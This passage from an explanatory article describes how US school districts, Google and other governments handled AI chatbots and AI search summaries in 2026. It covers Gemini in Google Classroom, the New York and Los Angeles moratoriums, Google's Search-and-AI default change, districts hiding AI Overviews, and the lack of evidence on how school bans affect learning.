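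The method also requires the user to know enough to commit to an answer. A ten-year-old who has no idea how many moons Saturn has can only guess, and a guess gives her no reason to doubt the chatbot. A teacher preparing a worksheet is in a better position because she can write her own answer key first, compare it with the chatbot's, and look up the questions on which they differ. She will still miss any mistake that she and the chatbot share.

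## Whether schools can switch it off

If pupils can't reliably catch a chatbot's errors, a school can try banning it. American districts did so within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Mills Rodrigo recounts that Los Angeles banned it that December, New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. By May, New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent said his district was looking into a more permissive policy.

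Blocking ChatGPT was technically simple in 2023 because it was a single website that a school's filter could block. Since then, companies have built chatbots and model-written answers into software that schools already use, including search engines. A district that wants to ban them now has to check regularly which of its software includes them.

### Gemini in Google Classroom

In August 2026 Google added a tab for its Gemini chatbot to pupils' accounts in Google Classroom, the software many schools use to set and collect work. Until then, only students aged 18 and over could use Gemini there. The tab was available on the web from 10 August and on mobile devices from 17 August (Google, 2026). Pupils can use it to make flashcards and practice quizzes from course materials, or ask it for help with writing and maths.

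According to Google's help page, pupils under 18 see the tab only if "Gemini in Classroom" is on in the administrator's settings, along with at least one of two other services, the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook (apparently the current name for NotebookLM). EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (2026) reports that the tab was on by default for eligible users. A district that had allowed either of the other services would therefore get the tab unless somebody turned it off, even if it had allowed only Notebook, perhaps because Notebook answers from documents a teacher has chosen. Districts that had refused both services did not get the tab.

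Google pointed out that it had announced the change in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. Critics objected to Gemini being on by default. In *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026), Justin Reich, who studies education technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that schools normally get time to weigh a new feature before they adopt it. Torney, whose institute had rated Gemini "High Risk", complained that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission". A June announcement also reaches American schools around the start of the summer holiday, when few people are there to act on it.

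Michael Martin, the new principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, learned about the change from a news story. He told Jiang that Gemini was turned off at his school because not all the teachers had been trained to use it. Yet the photographs with the article show a social studies teacher at the same school supervising pupils on their first day with the Gemini app. The discrepancy may arise because the tab and the app have separate switches, so one can be on while the other is off.

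### The two moratoriums

New York announced its moratorium on 2 September. It bans AI tools for pupils up to eighth grade this school year, with a few exceptions, and lets high schools use a limited set of approved tools. Klein says the ban affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's enrolment. Later the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium that covers pupils of all ages but applies only to the district's own devices.

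Mills Rodrigo estimates that Los Angeles has 378,000 pupils, while the Associated Press says half a million. The larger number probably includes independent charter schools, which receive public money but run themselves, so the smaller one is likely closer to the number the moratorium covers. Using the smaller number, the two cities have restricted AI for just under a million children, or about 2% of American public school pupils.

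These bans may last longer than the ChatGPT blocks of 2023, which nobody had organised to defend. Parents and teachers campaigned for the current moratoriums, and Mills Rodrigo expects them to fight any attempt to lift the restrictions. Both districts have given themselves a year to write a permanent policy.

### Google makes Search and AI one decision

On 3 November, Google announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) that it would turn off Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search for all K-12 student accounts until school administrators turned them on. This change addresses the complaint about defaults, since schools that do nothing will no longer receive a chatbot, but their students will also lose Google Search.

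*Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's reasons. Google said it had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, believed that "schools should have control over AI in their classrooms", and wanted to give school leaders the confidence to use AI as they saw fit. It did not say in the announcement what would happen to a school that wanted Search without AI. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told *The New York Times* that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", so pupils at a school that refuses AI will see a message from their school that Search isn't available.

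Kelly Gonez of the Los Angeles school board called Google's move a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). Gonez thought the timing was no coincidence, because the country's two largest districts had restricted AI two months earlier. The dates fit Google's account equally well, since the moratoriums were also the loudest feedback the company received that autumn. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, expects some schools to accept AI reluctantly because they can't do without Search.

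Phillips's technical claim is partly right. Search engines have used machine learning for years to interpret queries and rank pages, and removing it would change the product. But the campaigners object only to the written answer at the top of the page, which Google already omits for many searches, showing only links. Google could presumably do the same for every search from a school account, so "not possible" seems to describe what it is willing to offer, though it may have commercial or engineering reasons not to maintain a separate version.

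### Los Angeles hides the summaries

The Los Angeles school district switched off AI Overviews in Google searches on its devices without Google's help, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026), an Associated Press report. Members of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday 13 November, and by the following Monday the overviews had disappeared. The district did not announce the change, but parents collected videos of their children's laptop screens, and the district confirmed it when the group asked. The district described the suspension as temporary and said it wanted pupils' experiences to be "age-appropriate and safe".

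Mid-November is the better date for the block. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) and the Associated Press both report that the change appeared over a single weekend, and parents would probably have noticed it sooner if it had begun in September. Merod writes that the district has blocked the summaries "since putting its own restrictions in place in September", which could mean either that the block began that month or that it came at some point afterward. A mid-November start means that Google's model-written answers still appeared on Los Angeles's district devices for about ten weeks after the district banned generative AI on them.

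Fairfax County in Virginia, another large district, has developed a plug-in that removes the summaries, and other districts are considering different search providers. Some are considering dropping Google products altogether unless the company gives them a permanent way to remove AI. That would be a much bigger step, because many schools also depend on Google for laptops, documents and homework. Changing only the search engine would be easier, but it would solve the problem only if schools could turn off the new engine's AI answers.

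Much of what Google announced in November has yet to happen:

| Change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini tab in Classroom for under-18s | Available since August where district settings allow it |
| New York and Los Angeles moratoriums | In effect for this school year |
| Guided Learning in Google Classroom | Available worldwide since 3 November |
| Guided Learning in Google Search | Trial in some US schools, due to begin in late November |
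| Search and Gemini off by default for K-12 accounts | Announced, not yet in effect |
| AI Overviews hidden in Los Angeles | In effect since mid-November, for an unstated period |

McNeal expects the new defaults early next year, but EconoTimes notes that Google's announcement gave no date. Google promised schools more details "in the coming months". It told the news agency AFP that it would introduce the controls first in the United States and then worldwide, so schools elsewhere may soon face the same choice.

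Merod reported on 1 December that more district leaders and policymakers were objecting. A day later, Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* covered new safety and privacy commitments from Microsoft, Google's main rival in school software.

### Why banning chatbots leaves model answers in place

Even if a school blocks ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app, a pupil who types "how many moons does Saturn have" into Google may still read an answer written by a language model, without choosing to use one.

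An ordinary filter can't easily remove AI search summaries, because filters mostly work by web address and a summary arrives at the same address as the links beneath it. Blocking that address removes both. A chatbot has its own address, so a school can block it without blocking the rest of the web.

Torney wrote in the summer that no parent, administrator or student could turn off the AI in Google Search. That is still true of Google's own settings. The tools that Los Angeles and Fairfax use must work differently, most likely by removing the summary from the results page after it reaches the pupil's browser. A teacher could also ask a class to add "-ai" to every search, as Mittal and colleagues' participants did, though nine-year-olds would often forget.

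Removing the summary from the results page is a fragile method, because the tool has to recognise the summary and Google often redesigns the page. After a redesign, the summaries can return until somebody updates the tool. The method also works only in browsers that the school manages, and the school has to block AI Mode, Google's more conversational search, as well. A district with one technician may not keep up with this work, which a district the size of Los Angeles can pay people to do. Tammy Wincup, who runs Securly, told Jiang that tracking Gemini across Google's products was already a game of "whack-a-mole". Securly sells online safety services to schools, so it gains from their worries.

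Suppose a pupil looks up ten things for school in a week, four on a school laptop and six at home. At school she asks a chatbot once and searches Google three times, and two of those searches show an AI summary. At home, five of her six searches give her an answer written by a model, which makes eight such answers in all. Blocking chatbots at school would remove one of the eight, or none if she types the same question into Google and gets a summary. Blocking the summaries too would remove all three at school, but the school has no control over the five at home.

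Google's plan to bring Guided Learning into Search would change what pupils see, but probably not for simple factual questions. The feature is meant to appear when the software detects certain requests for homework help. Google's examples are a complex physics problem and a book report, where pupils will get prompts and steps before any answer. A question about how many moons Saturn has involves no steps to work through, so a pupil who asks it will presumably still get a number.

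#### Would hiding the summaries reduce mistakes?

It might not. In Bink and colleagues' experiment, wrong overviews lowered the share of correct answers from 66% to 43%, but most real summaries are right. If 9% of them are wrong, as in the February test of AI Overviews, people do better overall with summaries as long as more than about 68% of those who see a correct one give the right answer:

0.91 × 68% + 0.09 × 43% ≈ 66%

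Bink and colleagues didn't test correct overviews, but probably at least 68% of people would answer correctly with the right answer at the top of the page. These figures come from adults and one medical question, so they can't show what would happen in a classroom, but they suggest that hiding the overviews could lead pupils to write down slightly more wrong answers.

The better argument for hiding overviews is that pupils may open more pages without them. In the same experiment, people who had only links were more likely to open a result than those who also had an overview. Even if overviews are usually correct, a school has a good reason to remove them in lessons where it wants pupils to practise opening and comparing pages.

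### Age limits in other countries and in company rules

Guidance that China's education ministry published in May 2025 sets different rules by age. Primary pupils may not use open-ended text generation on their own, but teachers may use it with them in class. Lower-secondary pupils may examine the reasoning in generated text, and upper-secondary pupils may use the technology in inquiry projects. This is closer to supervised use than to New York's moratorium, which keeps most pupils from using the technology until about the age of 14. The Chinese rules concern tools that a child chooses to use, and are harder to apply to a summary that appears without the child asking for it.

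Britain has no comparable age rule. When a Conservative raised the "Wild West of AI chatbots", the education minister Paul Waugh replied that chatbots should not be used in schools, as Tes reported on 17 November. His reply expressed an opinion or intention and did not create a rule. The government's earlier statements were milder. In June another minister, Olivia Bailey, recognised both opportunities and risks in AI in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026). She referred schools to guidance that makes safety "the top priority" in decisions about generative AI, and to standards for filtering and monitoring. Two weeks before the chatbot remark, Waugh had said that the government was working on a code of practice for education technology, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026). If such a code required suppliers to provide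 a switch for AI summaries, it could go further than a filtering standard, because schools wouldn't need plug-ins.

Companies' own rules already restrict many pupils' use of chatbots, at least in principle. Jiang reports that Gemini was the only chatbot open to school pupils of every age. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default, and administrators can turn it on only for students aged 13 and over. Anthropic bars minors from using Claude and limits its classroom product to teachers. OpenAI excludes students from its free workspace for teachers. In August it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which runs on personal accounts.

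That last arrangement weakens a school's control. When pupils use a chatbot through school accounts, the district can change its settings and see whether they use it. With a personal account, the district can only block the website on its own devices and network. The age limits also depend on the companies finding out how old their users are. More than half of the 9- to 12-year-olds in the Common Sense Media survey had used a chatbot, though most of the well-known ones were not meant for children that young.

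### Use at home and on phones

Los Angeles's moratorium restricts AI on the district's devices, so pupils can still use it on their own phones during the school day unless a separate rule prevents that. Martin said that nearly all of his pupils in Ohio already had Gemini on their phones. A school year of 180 six-hour days covers about a fifth of a child's waking hours in a year, and pupils do much of their looking up for homework, outside those hours.

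Blocking chatbots in lessons will also move some use to after school. A pupil may save a question for the evening, when no teacher can look at the answer. But getting around a block takes effort, and pupils say they use AI mostly to save time. Many won't bother for a question about moons when the textbook is on the desk. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Restriction probably works best with the youngest children. Fewer of them have their own phones, few turn to a chatbot first for help with schoolwork, and a larger share of their searching probably happens with an adult nearby. For a seventeen-year-old with a phone and a personal ChatGPT account, blocking chatbots on school laptops changes little outside class. New York set its age cutoff roughly where this reasoning suggests. Los Angeles has one rule for every age, which is simpler to enforce on a shared set of laptops.

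It may still be worth controlling what happens in class. A teacher who wants thirty pupils to spend half an hour comparing sources needs the chatbot and the summary off only for that time, whatever the pupils do at home. A ban meant to stop children from believing false answers has to work nearly everywhere, and a school can't achieve that. It also can't prevent pupils from having a chatbot write their homework, though it can set more of the work in class.

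### The missing evidence

No published study appears to have measured how a school ban on chatbots affects pupils' learning, or even how much they use chatbots. The bans of 2022 and 2023 were short, and New York's chancellor changed course within five months. Experiments that randomly assigned adults to use a chatbot or a search engine provide some evidence about what a pupil would gain or lose by switching. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a ban, because participants assigned to Google generally used it, while pupils under a ban may find other ways to use a chatbot.

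The moratoriums could produce better evidence if somebody collects it. Researchers could compare New York's eighth graders, who are under the ban, with eighth graders in similar cities that have no ban, provided that they have scores from before September for both groups. This would be fairer than a comparison with New York's ninth graders, who may use approved tools but are a year older and have just changed schools. Pupils should take the test without any tools, and it should include some questions on facts and some on finding and judging sources. Researchers would also have to ask pupils privately what they use at home. Otherwise, if scores didn't change, nobody could tell whether chatbots make no difference or pupils had kept using them.

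Los Angeles can run a more precise test because its summaries disappeared over one weekend. The district may have records of which pages pupils opened on its laptops before and after 16 November. If children behave like the adults in Bink and colleagues' experiment, they should have opened at least one result in a noticeably larger share of searches after that date. A rise would show that pupils read more pages, but not that they learned more from them. The check would take little work, and the district has until next autumn to decide what to do when its moratorium ends.
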